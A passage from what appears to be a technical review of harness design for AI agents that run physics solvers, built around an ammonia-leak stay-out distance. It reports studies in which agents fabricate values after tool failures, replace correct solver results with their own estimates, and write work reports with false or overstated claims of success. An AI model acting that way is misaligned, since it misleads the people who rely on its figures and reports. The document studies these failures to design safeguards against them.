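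All three rules would suit the ammonia agent, but the same project provides evidence against relying on fixed rules. Yuan and Ramanathan compared their rule-based system with an agent that could choose how to read and convert the data. Both systems used Claude Fable 5, and the agent extracted 52.6 per cent of the curves successfully, compared with 20.9 per cent for the rule-based system. In one case, the rule-based system stated the right conversion equation but didn't use it, while the agent applied it.

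The comparison covers the whole process, including reading the figures, so it doesn't show how much the conversion rules mattered. Physics papers also contain conventions that nobody anticipated when writing the list, whereas a plume program has perhaps ten inputs, and engineers can list every unit in advance. The standard of success was also too loose for safety work. A curve counted as correct if it covered the right range and 90 per cent of its points were within a factor of two, so an error like the one in the ammonia limit, a factor of 1.4, could pass.

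### Checking the inputs against each other

Each input can be reasonable on its own while the combination is impossible. The harness can test for this with constraints, which are rules that link two or more inputs. For the ammonia site, they could include:

- Stability class F requires night-time and a light wind.
- If the ammonia is escaping as a liquid, the agent can't use the plume program.
- The averaging time of the limit must be one that the program supports.
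- The leak can't release more ammonia than the tank holds.

Comparing the total release with the tank's contents also helps to catch unit errors. A leak of 50 g/s releases 180 kg in an hour, which is plausible for a tank holding 2 tonnes. If the agent enters 50 kg/s, the total is 180 tonnes, and the harness can reject the call.

When a constraint fully determines a value, the harness should calculate that value instead of checking the agent's version. In the graphene project, for example, the flow rate, temperature, pressure and tube diameter determine the inlet speed. If the harness calculates the speed, the agent doesn't have to supply it, but the agent could still get one of the other four values wrong.

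### Asking the crew to confirm the case

Inputs can satisfy every constraint and still not be what the crew meant. The harness should therefore read the case back to the crew before it runs the solver, for instance: "Ammonia escaping as a gas, 50 grams per second, open ground, one-hour limit of 160 ppm. Is this right?"

Ordinary code should build this sentence from the final tool call. If the model writes it from the conversation, it may repeat the crew's request correctly even though the tool call contains something else.

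The crew can see whether liquid is spraying from the fitting, but few of them would notice that a limit should be in ppm instead of mg/m³. The read-back should therefore concentrate on facts they can observe. It should also be short, because people asked to approve a long list in an emergency will probably do so without reading it.

### Refusing to run when a value is missing

Chowdhury and colleagues found that models often answer questions that lack necessary information. The design of the tool call can make this worse. If the leak rate is a required number and the format has no way to say "unknown", the model has to make up a number to complete the call. A safer procedure has four steps:

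1. The harness gives safety-critical inputs no default value.
2. The tool call accepts "unknown" for each of them.
3. For each number from the crew, the agent quotes the words it came from, and the harness checks that they appear in the crew's message.
4. If a value is unknown or has no source, the harness asks the crew one question. If they can't answer it, the request goes to the duty engineer.

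Checking the source catches numbers the agent invented but not ones it misunderstood. For example, the "50" in the crew's message could be the pipe's diameter in millimetres. The risk of such misunderstandings is another reason for the read-back.

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural engineering agent that has such rules in the model's instructions instead of in code. Instructions make a model more likely to ask for a missing value, but only code can prevent it from going ahead without one. The researchers tested the rules with 33 requests, some of which were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and the agent handled 30 correctly. It passed all 33 after they fixed the causes of the three failures, but they had used the same requests to find those faults, so new requests could still cause problems.

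### PhyNiKCE: selecting compatible examples

Several systems from 2026 go beyond checking and let code do part of the set-up. PhyNiKCE is an agent for OpenFOAM, a free program that simulates fluid flow. An OpenFOAM case consists of many text files whose settings depend on each other. For example, the inlet data required depend on whether the gas can be compressed.

Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PhyNiKCE*, treat the set-up as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding values that meet a list of conditions at the same time. Their system works like this:

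1. Code sorts about 400 tutorial cases by solver, turbulence model and whether the flow is compressible.
2. For each new file, it looks for examples that match the request on these features. If it finds none, it drops one condition after another in a fixed order.
3. For inlets, walls and other boundaries, it adds rules from OpenFOAM's source code about which values are compulsory.
4. The model writes the file with the help of the examples and rules.
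5. If the simulation crashes, the model gets up to 30 attempts to correct it, with new examples chosen to suit the error.

The researchers tested PhyNiKCE on the flow around an aircraft wing section and through a nozzle, using Gemini 2.5 models and 100 runs for each version of the system. It set up 51 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 26 per cent for an earlier agent with simpler search rules. It also needed 9 rounds of correction per case instead of 22.

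Although 81 per cent of PhyNiKCE's simulations started successfully, many later diverged or gave unphysical results. The 10 per cent that ran to the end but simulated the wrong case are more worrying. In one, the air met the wing at 0° instead of the requested 10°. The settings were all compatible, so they broke no constraint. Code could have caught this error by calculating the angle from the inflow velocity and comparing it with the request.

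The constraints also control only which examples the model sees. The model still writes the file and can depart from those examples. When the search finds no good match, it can use examples that share only the type of file. Newer models would probably score higher, but the case would still need to be compared with the request.

### The three-layer checker for structural design

The agent that Luo and colleagues developed designs beams, trusses and frames. Software checks its work in three layers:

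1. Before release, ten standard problems test the solver against exact formulas, with a tolerance of 1 per cent, or against a separate commercial program, with a tolerance of 2 to 3 per cent.
2. Before each calculation, code checks that the structure has parts, supports and loads. It then draws the structure and asks the user to confirm it.
3. After the calculation, code compares the stresses and deflections with the limits in the building code. If the design breaks a limit, the model learns which one and by how much, and can revise the design up to ten times.

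In 44 test cases, the share of designs that met the building code rose from 56.8 per cent without this feedback to 98.6 per cent with it. Adding more agents without the feedback made no difference. Six of the 440 runs with feedback produced a design that broke the building code, and the system labelled all six as failures.

However, the 98.6 per cent is weak evidence about set-up errors, because the system checks the structure that the agent entered. Suppose the user asks for a 12 m beam and the agent reads 6 m. For the same load per metre, the deflection as a fraction of the permitted value grows with the cube of the length, so a beam that only just passes at 6 m would sag by eight times the permitted value at 12 m. The building-code check would still approve it.

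The drawing in the second layer should prevent this, but in the main tests the researchers used a script to confirm the drawing, and they don't report how many misread dimensions real users would notice. The automatic check on supports is also minimal. It requires only one fixed direction of movement, but a flat structure needs at least three to stay in place. With a person answering the questions, a design takes 5 to 12 minutes, which is acceptable in an office but too slow for the ammonia crew.

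### Reliability by Architecture: building the inputs in code

Taverniers and colleagues moved more of the work into code than the developers of the other two systems did. In their agent for carbon dioxide storage, the model extracts the requested values from the text and writes the parts of the input file that no rules cover. Code does the rest, including converting units, calculating the initial pressure underground and setting the pressure in the wells. It accepts a result only if the simulation finishes, passes the physical checks and matches the request.

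The researchers added the parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran each version 20 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two problems without faults in the rock.

| Version | Input files in a valid format | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus code that corrects the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
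| Plus code that calculates the physical inputs | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The model learned the format, but not the physics, from the documentation. Without the calculated inputs, it got the initial pressure and temperature wrong in all ten attempts at one problem, and the well pressures wrong in nine of ten attempts at the other. The checks rejected every faulty file, which kept out dangerous results but left no usable ones. Checks alone are enough only if the agent usually gets the inputs right. The ammonia calculation has so few inputs that code can supply nearly all of them.

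A perfect score in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 84 per cent. The researchers also used these two problems to develop the rules, so the score on unfamiliar problems could be lower.

To test what happens without input checks, they put seven errors into a valid file, one at a time. Four stopped the simulator, and a fifth failed the physical checks afterwards. The other two passed. One was a negative rock density, which the input checks normally reject. The other gave the layer that seals in the carbon dioxide the same permeability as the porous storage rock below it. That value is normal for storage rock, but it meant the layer was no longer a seal.

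This kind of mix-up is difficult to catch even with the input checks on. One check compares the permeabilities in the file with the requested value, but it passes if any one of them is within a factor of 12. It can catch a gross unit error but not a value assigned to the wrong layer. A check for the ammonia site would have the same problem if it confirmed only that "160" appears somewhere in the tool call.

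The system also keeps an incomplete record of where its values came from. It logs the default values the code supplies, though it doesn't ask the user to approve them. But it doesn't record which values the model made up, because the input file looks the same whether a number came from the request or from the model. Requiring a source for every argument would fix this.

Finally, the researchers tried a second model call to find contradictions between the request and the input file that the code had missed. They gave it 12 faulty files and the 12 correct originals. It found all 12 errors but approved only one of the correct files and sent the other 11 to a person. The researchers left this reviewer out of the main system. At the ammonia site, where at most 1 request in 10 may go to the duty engineer, it would need far fewer false alarms to be usable.

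## Checking that the reported number is the one the solver computed

Even when the plume program returns the correct distance, the crew may receive a different one, because the agent has to read the result and write it into an answer. It can fail at this in four ways. In the examples below, the program has correctly calculated 89 m.

| Failure | Example | Reported distance | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
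| The agent never reads the result | The program saves its report to a file, and the agent repeats an answer from the morning, when the wind was 9 m/s | 59 m | No tool return contains the new result |
| It reads the wrong item | It takes the distance for a limit of 300 ppm instead of 160 ppm | 65 m | The reported number is in the tool return, next to a different limit |
| It alters the value | It writes 89 feet instead of 89 metres | 27 m | The digits, sign or unit differ from those in the tool return |
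| It replaces the value | The model expects a leak of this size to need about 50 m and writes that | 50 m | The tool return contains the right value, and the reported number appears nowhere in it |

An override occurs when the model replaces a correct value from the solver with its own. These four failures need different remedies. An instruction to open the file may fix an unread result, but it does not address a model that reads the result and still reports its own estimate. An agent can also report a result without running anything. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents abstain when they should, includes such a case among its 25 examples of agent failures.

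Agents' reports often contain errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents had written about their own work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. That figure covers false or unsupported claims of any kind, not just wrong numbers. In a separate collection of errors that agents had admitted to, 69 per cent of the claims overstated success, for instance by announcing a repair that didn't work.

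### An experiment that located the loss

A wrong answer rarely shows where the agent went wrong. The agent may have run a faulty simulation, missed a correct result, or read the result and then written something else. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found a way to tell these errors apart. They used PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and the substances dissolved in it. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so they could repeat every simulation an agent had run and see exactly what each one had computed.

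The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions, such as what the pH of pure water is after someone adds a little sulphuric acid. The researchers started with 200 questions and dropped 42 that proved defective when they ran the simulations themselves. The wrong options usually differed from the right one only in the last digit, so a model couldn't find the answer by estimating. No model scored above 46.2 per cent without the simulator.

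In this study, PHREEQC's reports reached about 847,000 characters. Many harnesses save such long output to a file instead of putting all of it into the model's context, which is the text the model can see. The researchers therefore compared two ways of delivering the same report. In one, the harness pasted the report into the context, shortening it if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and could read any lines of the report.

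The agents often had the simulator write a few chosen quantities to a second file, with more digits than in the report. In the sulphuric acid question, the pH was 2.751 in the report and 2.75065 in the second file. GPT-5.1 opened only the second file, truncated the value to 2.750 and chose that option, which was wrong.

The researchers repeated all 11,007 simulations and searched every tool return the agents had received. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they then asked:

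1. Did any of the agent's simulations produce the right value?
2. If so, did the agent see it?
3. If it saw the value, did it answer with it?

The table gives results for the models with full logs. The "seen" percentages are shares of the runs that computed the value, and the "answered" percentages are shares of the runs counted as "seen".

| Model | Delivery of the report | Never opened the report | Computed | Seen | Answered |
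|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | In the context | 0% | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | As a file | 53.0% | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | In the context | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | As a file | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | In the context | 0% | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | As a file | 41.8% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | As a file | 10.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

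Delivering the report as a file barely changed how often GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value, but they more often failed to see or report it afterwards. The share of runs in which GPT-5.2 computed, saw and reported the right value, calculated by multiplying the rates for the three steps, fell from 60 to 47 per cent.

These runs also differed in the simulations the agents wrote, so the researchers made a stricter comparison. They took 131 of GPT-5.2's runs, stopped each one just after its first successful simulation and continued it from there, both with the report in the context and with the report in a file. The model could read files and answer but could not run anything new. Over three repeats, it answered correctly 71.2 per cent of the time with the report in the context and 61.8 per cent with the file, a difference of 9.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5).

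GPT-5.4 had the same fault, but its overall accuracy hardly changed because it happened to compute the right value more often when the report came as a file. An engineer who looked only at the final scores would have missed the fault.

Much of the loss came from truncating numbers instead of rounding them. In some runs, the value the agent saw would have given the right option if rounded and a wrong one if truncated. GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 26 of 35 such runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35. But even if every truncated answer had counted as correct, GPT-5.1 would still have been 8.5 points worse with the file. Sometimes the agent had defined a file that contained a different quantity, such as the logarithm of a substance's activity, and answered from that.

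### Naming the right file

Zhang and colleagues tried two instructions, one of which explained how to round and told the model not to truncate. This instruction did not consistently help. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 still did not open the report about half the time, and they chose the truncated option in about 70% of the runs where the choice mattered.

The other instruction named the report as the authoritative source and told the agent not to answer from its own files. Given this instruction, the GPT models left the report unopened in less than 2 per cent of runs, and when they saw the right value they answered with it 99 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was again as accurate as it had been with the report in its context. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 81.6 per cent, about eight points higher than with either way of delivering the report alone. GPT-5.1 also improved but stayed about five points below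 its best.

Pasting in every report that fit, and using a file only for longer ones, worked about as well. Engineers can do this without knowing anything about the solver's files.

The study tested only one wording of each instruction. It covered GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers left Gemini out of most analyses because it often gave no usable answer. The Claude models ran without extended reasoning and the GPT models at default settings. It is unclear whether newer models, or the same ones with more time to reason, would still skip the report. The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to cause the skipping, since GPT-5.4 also left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions without answer options.

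Errors as small as 0.001 in pH, or 89.2 m truncated to 89 m, would rarely matter in the field. Leaving the report unopened is more worrying, because a plume program's report should also contain warnings, for example that 89 m is outside the model's domain of validity, and an agent that reads only its own extract would miss them. A stay-out distance and its warnings take up only a few lines, so the harness can always put them directly into the agent's context.

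Even then, the model may not use what it sees. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) looked at coding tasks in which agents came across a complete solution but didn't use it. In more than 96 per cent of these attempts on one benchmark, SWE-Bench, the agents' reasoning never mentioned the solution, and no agent avoided it out of suspicion. Those agents hadn't asked for the solution, so they probably had less reason to notice it than an agent has to notice a result it requested.

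### When the model prefers its own number

The PHREEQC study doesn't measure overrides separately from other reporting errors. A model that is given the right value and reports a wrong one may have miscopied it, guessed, or replaced it with its own estimate.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the cases where overriding a tool does harm, which are those where the tool is right and the model's memory is wrong. It used 542 questions about facts such as people, places and dates. Each model first had to give its best answer from memory, then received the question again with a tool return that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. This let them pick out the harmful cases.

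Four instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the correct tool in 86.0 to 93.1 per cent of these cases. The remaining cases include refusals and unrelated answers as well as overrides. Even if only a tenth of them were overrides, the override rate would be several times the ammonia site's limit of 1 in 1,000 for distances that are too short.

Training a model to resist wrong tool results can also make it more likely to ignore correct ones. The researchers tried to teach models to keep a correct answer when the tool was wrong. One training method raised the share of cases in which Mistral 7B did this from 10.9 to 53.4 per cent, but lowered the share in which it followed a correct tool from 86.0 to 57.9 per cent. The same method improved Llama 3.1 8B without a clear loss. A team that trains its own model to be sceptical of tools therefore has to test it on both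 correct and wrong tool results.

Mathematics may be especially prone to such conflicts. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models the same questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. The two answers differed on 14.1 per cent of the questions for GPT-4o and 83.2 per cent for one small Llama 3 model. Disagreement was most common in mathematics and science, and it often exceeded 70 per cent for arithmetic.

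A model can override a tool when its answer from memory differs from the tool's, but a difference doesn't mean that it did. When GPT-4o's two answers differed, the tool's was correct about half the time, the one from memory was correct about a fifth of the time, and otherwise neither was. The researchers also report a "memory bias" of 41.9 per cent for GPT-4o, but this can't serve as an override rate because they define it in two incompatible ways, as the chance that the model uses its memory when the tool is right and as a general tendency to rely on memory.

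Models may also discard a result that is good enough. *SIRIS* (2026), a study of how agents handle simulation errors, cites earlier research in which models often rejected tool outputs whose errors were irrelevant to the task.

There is little evidence on the strongest models or on physical quantities. Anthropic has examined "misrepresenting tool results" in one of its models, so the problem isn't confined to small models. The two most relevant experiments on physical quantities give only indirect evidence. In the grid tests by Rojas and colleagues, three models from 2026 reported the solver's line flows almost unchanged. In the PHREEQC study, when the report was in the context, the GPT models answered wrongly in 1 to 6 per cent of the runs in which they had seen the right value. Overrides can account for only some of these errors.

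Neither experiment tested the case where an override seems most likely, when the solver returns a correct result that looks wrong. For example, on a clear, calm night the plume program returns a distance of about 355 m for a leak that needed 89 m that afternoon. A model could easily mistake the longer distance for an error and "correct" it. There is better evidence for the opposite danger, that an agent accepts a wrong result from a tool, including *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026). That danger calls for different safeguards.

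### Tool output that misleads the agent

An agent can also copy a tool's output faithfully and still mislead the crew. Code called a formatter usually converts the solver's internal result into text before the model receives it. If the formatter leaves something out, the model cannot recover it.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) identifies four kinds of faulty formatting in a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. Jeffries wrote a second version of each output that included the missing facts and some instructions for using them. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions from both versions. Each percentage below is based on 120 answers.

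| What the output left out | Example | Unsupported claims with the faulty version | With the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the tool had searched | "Searched the FULL text", after at most a million characters | 100% | 8% |
| How many results existed | "Found 20 document(s)", when 4,772 matched | 62% | 0% |
| That a value was an estimate | A page number calculated from the position in the text | 100% | 20% |
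| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | A document number that could pass for a scan number | 100% | 94% |

The plume program that starts its search at 100 m could have the first of these faults. If its formatter prints "No concentration above 160 ppm found", the agent will reasonably tell the crew that no barrier is needed. If it instead prints "Searched from 100 m to 10 km only", the agent could notice that the program skipped the area around the leak.

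Comparing the agent's answer with the tool's output can't catch such faults, because both lack the same fact. Jeffries had three models check false answers. For the first three faults in the table, the models accepted the answers all 90 times when they saw the faulty output and rejected them all 90 times when they saw the repaired output. Engineers therefore have to check the formatter itself by comparing its text with the program's full internal result.

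The models still confused the two identifiers almost as often as before. Users had asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. Even when it was labeled as a document number, the models usually presented it as the scan number, and only 7 of 120 answers correctly stated that the output contained no scan number. This mistake could go unnoticed in the live system because nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for another item. Jeffries studied a single system, which he knew well, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

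### Real numbers in the wrong place

Agents that write scientific papers make a related mistake. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 211 results reported in papers by nine agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and developers of open models, against the files from the agents' own experiments. It found 53 results without proper support, of which six were missing from the files and 47 were in the files but belonged to something other than what the paper claimed.

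One paper reported a standard deviation from a different run as an error of 0.045. Another reported 1.57 as a multiplier for the operations a quantum program needs, but that number matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

A simple check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In this study, that check would have accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported results, because the files contained so many numbers that almost any value matched one. When the researchers deliberately made a result slightly wrong, the altered value still appeared somewhere in the files 88 per cent of the time.

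They therefore built a stricter checker, which works as follows:

1. It finds every stored value that matches the reported number after rounding.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels of each stored value, and keeps the best match.
3. It repeats this with up to ten slightly different numbers.
4. It approves the result only if the labels match well enough and the real number beats all the false ones.

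The checker approved 85 results, of which 78 (92 per cent) were properly supported. But it approved only about a third of all supported results, and most of the results it didn't approve were also supported. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, approved 95 per cent of the supported results, but it also approved 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker.

Neither method is accurate enough for a stay-out distance. Both also make the task harder than necessary, because they infer where a number came from after the agent has written it down. The harness at the ammonia site can record the source from the start.

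### Old results and wrong signs

Code that runs between the solver and the agent can introduce errors too. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, classify the errors that language models make when they write optimisation programs, which search for the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost of running a grid. Three of their 83 types of error occur after the solver has finished correctly:

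- The program reads out the wrong variable. In a delivery problem, it might list helper variables as if they were the chosen routes.
- It reports the wrong value for the quantity it optimised. Some solvers can only minimise, so programmers maximise a quantity by minimising its negative. If the program doesn't change the sign back afterwards, a profit of 500 appears as −500.
- It reads from an old result. A planning program that solves a new problem every hour may report the plan from the hour before.

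A negative distance is obviously wrong, but a wrong sign on a line's power is harder to spot because the sign usually gives the direction of flow. A result left over from an earlier run looks normal for both quantities. For example, if the wind drops to 2 m/s, the crew asks again and the new run fails, the agent could repeat the earlier 89 m when the answer should be 128 m.

Li and colleagues give no separate rates for these three errors. Their experts found errors in the solver code of 675 out of 6,292 model-written solutions, but that count includes many other mistakes. Language models were only moderately good at detecting errors in this group. The team's best detector scored 0.43 on a scale where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms.

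### Letting the harness insert the number

Rojas and colleagues call a system "solver-grounded" if every number in its answer comes from a trusted tool and the answer passes explicit checks. Some checks are physical, such as whether a voltage is within its limits. Others check that each reported number matches the tool's value within a set tolerance. If any check fails, the system must report the failure instead of inventing, extrapolating or quietly repairing the result.

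Their rule compares the numbers after the model has written them. For a safety-critical figure, it is better if the model never writes the number at all:

1. The harness stores every solver run in a record that the model can't edit. The record contains a run identifier, the time, the inputs, any warnings, and the name, unit and unrounded value of each output.
2. The model writes its answer with references in place of numbers, such as "run 17, stay-out distance".
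3. The harness checks that the run finished properly, that it is the latest one for this request, and that its inputs match the case the crew confirmed.
4. It replaces the reference with the value, converts the unit if necessary and applies the rounding rule from the requirement. It adds the unit, the conditions and the run identifier.
5. It searches the rest of the answer for numbers, including words such as "ninety", and rejects the answer if it finds one without a reference.
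6. If the model's second attempt also fails, the harness sends a prepared sentence containing the result. If there is no valid run, it passes the request to the duty engineer.

The plume program's unrounded result for the ammonia leak is 89.2 m, and the site rounds up to the next whole metre. The crew would therefore read: "Stay at least 90 m downwind of the leak. Ammonia, 160 ppm, one-hour average. Run 17, 14:32."

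This procedure prevents the model from truncating the distance, changing its unit or replacing it with its own estimate. The check in step 3 blocks old results and catches any tool call that changed after the crew approved the case. The run identifier lets an engineer find the inputs and repeat the calculation later.

The procedure makes the agent less flexible. If the crew asks how much farther back they must now stand than an hour ago, the model can't do the subtraction itself. It has to call a program that subtracts the distances and stores the difference as a new output. For a system with only one kind of answer, the prepared sentence in step 6 could be the normal reply, which would leave even less for the model to get wrong.

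Inserting numbers automatically doesn't fix errors from a faulty formatter or a wrong sign, because the harness inserts whatever value it receives. Engineers should therefore test the whole path from the solver to the record on cases they have worked out by hand, including some with negative values and some where the solver finds no answer.

### Picking the wrong row

A number can come from the right run and still be the wrong number. Suppose the site also uses a limit of 300 ppm for another purpose, and the plume program returns both distances:

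| Limit | Stay-out distance |
|---|---|
| 160 ppm | 89.2 m |
| 300 ppm | 64.6 m |

The agent refers to the lower row by mistake, and the harness prints 65 m. Every check on the number's origin passes, because run 17 exists, is the latest run, has correct inputs and has 64.6 m in its record. But a barrier at 65 m would stand in almost 300 ppm of ammonia, nearly twice the crew's limit.

Comparing the reported number with the solver's output helps only if the harness specifies which output to use. The reported 65 m differs from the value in the correct row by 24.2 m, far outside any sensible tolerance. But if the harness compares it with the closest value anywhere in the table, the difference is 0.4 m and the harness accepts the answer.

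The harness should therefore choose the row itself. The crew has already confirmed a limit of 160 ppm averaged over one hour, so the harness can look up the distance for those conditions. The model then refers only to "the stay-out distance for this request". An even simpler solution is to have the plume program calculate one limit per run, so its output has only one row.

Clear labels are a weaker safeguard. If the harness prints the limit next to the distance, an attentive supervisor might notice "300 ppm" and ask about it. But in Jeffries's experiment, labels did little to stop models from using the wrong kind of identifier. His cases had no correct identifier to choose, so models may do better with a table that contains the right row. Still, there is little reason to rely on that when ordinary code can select the row.

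Some wrong answers contain no number. If a crew member asks whether 70 m is far enough, a model that has read the wrong row may reply "yes", and a search for unreferenced numbers will miss the error. The harness should make this comparison too. It can subtract 70 m from the required 89.2 m, find that the crew is 19.2 m too close and supply the answer "no". Designers should treat phrases such as "far enough", "safe" and "within the limit" as results, and let the model use them only when a program has made the comparison.

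## Handling wrong or missing values from tools

The ammonia agent must not replace a correct result from the plume program with its own estimate, but it also must not pass on a wrong result. These duties can conflict. On a clear night, for example, the correct 355 m may look like an error, while the 89 m from a frozen wind feed looks normal.

A model told to trust its tools would rightly accept the 355 m, but it would also accept the stale 89 m. A model told to be suspicious would reject both. The timestamp on the wind reading is a much better basis for the decision than the plausibility of the number, and ordinary code can check it.

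### How often agents pass on wrong values

Over-reliance means that an agent passes on a wrong tool output that it could have questioned. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* measured it in 14 models by altering the outputs of three kinds of tool. The last column covers only questions that the model could answer correctly without the tool.

| Tool | What the researchers changed | Wrong content adopted | Adopted despite knowing the answer |
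|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Replaced the answer with a similar but wrong one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model that summarises documents | Replaced a main claim with a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Multiplied or divided each number by a factor of 1.01 to 2, and reversed half the signs | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The code executor is the closest to a physics solver. Its 300 problems were single arithmetic operations, which the models solved 85 per cent of the time without a tool. The adoption rate for wrong values ranged from 4.9 per cent for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. When the altered number kept its sign, the models adopted about half of them, even on problems they could solve. A stale wind reading wouldn't make a distance negative, so the same-sign figure is probably more relevant to the ammonia site than the average is.

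Some models detected the problem but still reported the wrong number. Two Qwen3 reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of the runs in which they adopted a wrong number from the code executor. In 64 to 73 per cent of those runs, their reasoning contained the correct value. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2 per cent of the answers with wrong content included a warning to the user.

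Six models adopted 40.2 per cent of the wrong numbers when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8 per cent when the same numbers came in the user's message. The tools available to the models also differed between the two conditions, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers tried several instructions on these six models. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut adoption of wrong results in the code test from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent and didn't reduce accuracy when the tool was right. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge worked about as well in that test, but in the search test it lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent. Training models to resist wrong tools had a similar drawback in the MemToC experiments.

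An adoption rate of 30 per cent is still far too high for a safety figure. Models can also check arithmetic but not the ammonia concentration at a particular site, so they would probably be even less likely to reject a wrong distance. Most of the 14 models were small or medium-sized. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 only on web search, where they adopted about half of the wrong answers. Newer models may do better.

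### Why an error message helps so much

Agents respond well to a tool that reports its own failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families by inserting one fault at a time into 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message (timeout, missing tool or rejected parameter) | 91.3% |
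| A wrong value in the normal format | 58.8% |
| The correct value | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents also report problems when the tool has worked correctly, so some of the 58.8 per cent are probably correct only by chance. The altered numbers were off by 20 to 60 per cent, about the same size as many of the errors in the ammonia example.

Kraishan also told two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed wrong values in 59.6 per cent of trials with this instruction and 60.6 per cent without it. The over-reliance study's instruction to verify helped more, perhaps because following it meant making further tool calls, not just looking at the same number again.

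Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied the opposite case, where the tool returns nothing usable. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance or a sensor reading, and the tool returned an error, an empty field, a redacted value or corrupted text. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or if it declined to give a value for an invented reason.

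None of the answers was dishonest when the tool's status field read "error", but 45.3 per cent were when it read "ok" and the value was redacted. The overall rate of dishonest answers was 14.1 per cent. It fell to 0.87 per cent when the researchers added a short instruction telling the model to first write a line declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED". It fell only to 6.5 per cent when they told the model to verify the result but gave it no such way to declare a failure.

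The harness can also detect the declaration with a simple text search. When the model declared a failure, the rest of its answer was honest at least 99.7 per cent of the time. However, every tool return in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good value. The instruction is also unlikely to help with a wind reading frozen at 4 m/s, because that value looks usable.

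When code finds a fault in one of the ammonia agent's readings, the harness should send the model an error that names the fault. If the harness sends a zero or an empty field instead, it is much more likely to end up in an answer.

### Answers based on partial data or on nothing

Agents don't always answer honestly when a tool returns an explicit error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents tasks with real files, databases and web requests, and made one of the tools fail in each of 2,100 runs. The share of runs that ended in a wrong answer stated as fact ranged from 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 to 26 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

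Of the faults, partial data led to such answers most often, in 38.3 per cent of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750 dollars. Many of these cases are closer to over-reliance than to fabrication, the term Kaynar and colleagues use, because an agent that correctly adds up the rows it received hasn't invented anything.

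To test whether the content was responsible, they varied only what the faulty call returned. Partial data led to wrong answers in 35.2 per cent of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8 per cent, and an explicit refusal in 16.0 per cent. Telling the agent never to make up values reduced the problem overall but not for partial data, since an agent that doesn't detect the gap has no reason to apply the instruction.

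They also built a monitor whose code checks whether the main values in an answer appear in any tool return and recalculates simple totals. A second, stronger model checks for other mistakes, such as answering a different question. The monitor cut wrong answers from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent and raised correct ones from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent. With partial data, wrong answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent, because a total of 32,000 matches the rows the agent received.

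The harness can detect partial data more directly by comparing the number of readings returned with the number expected. The ammonia site's wind sensor sends one reading a minute, so an hourly average needs 60 readings. If the database returns only 25, the harness should treat the average as missing.

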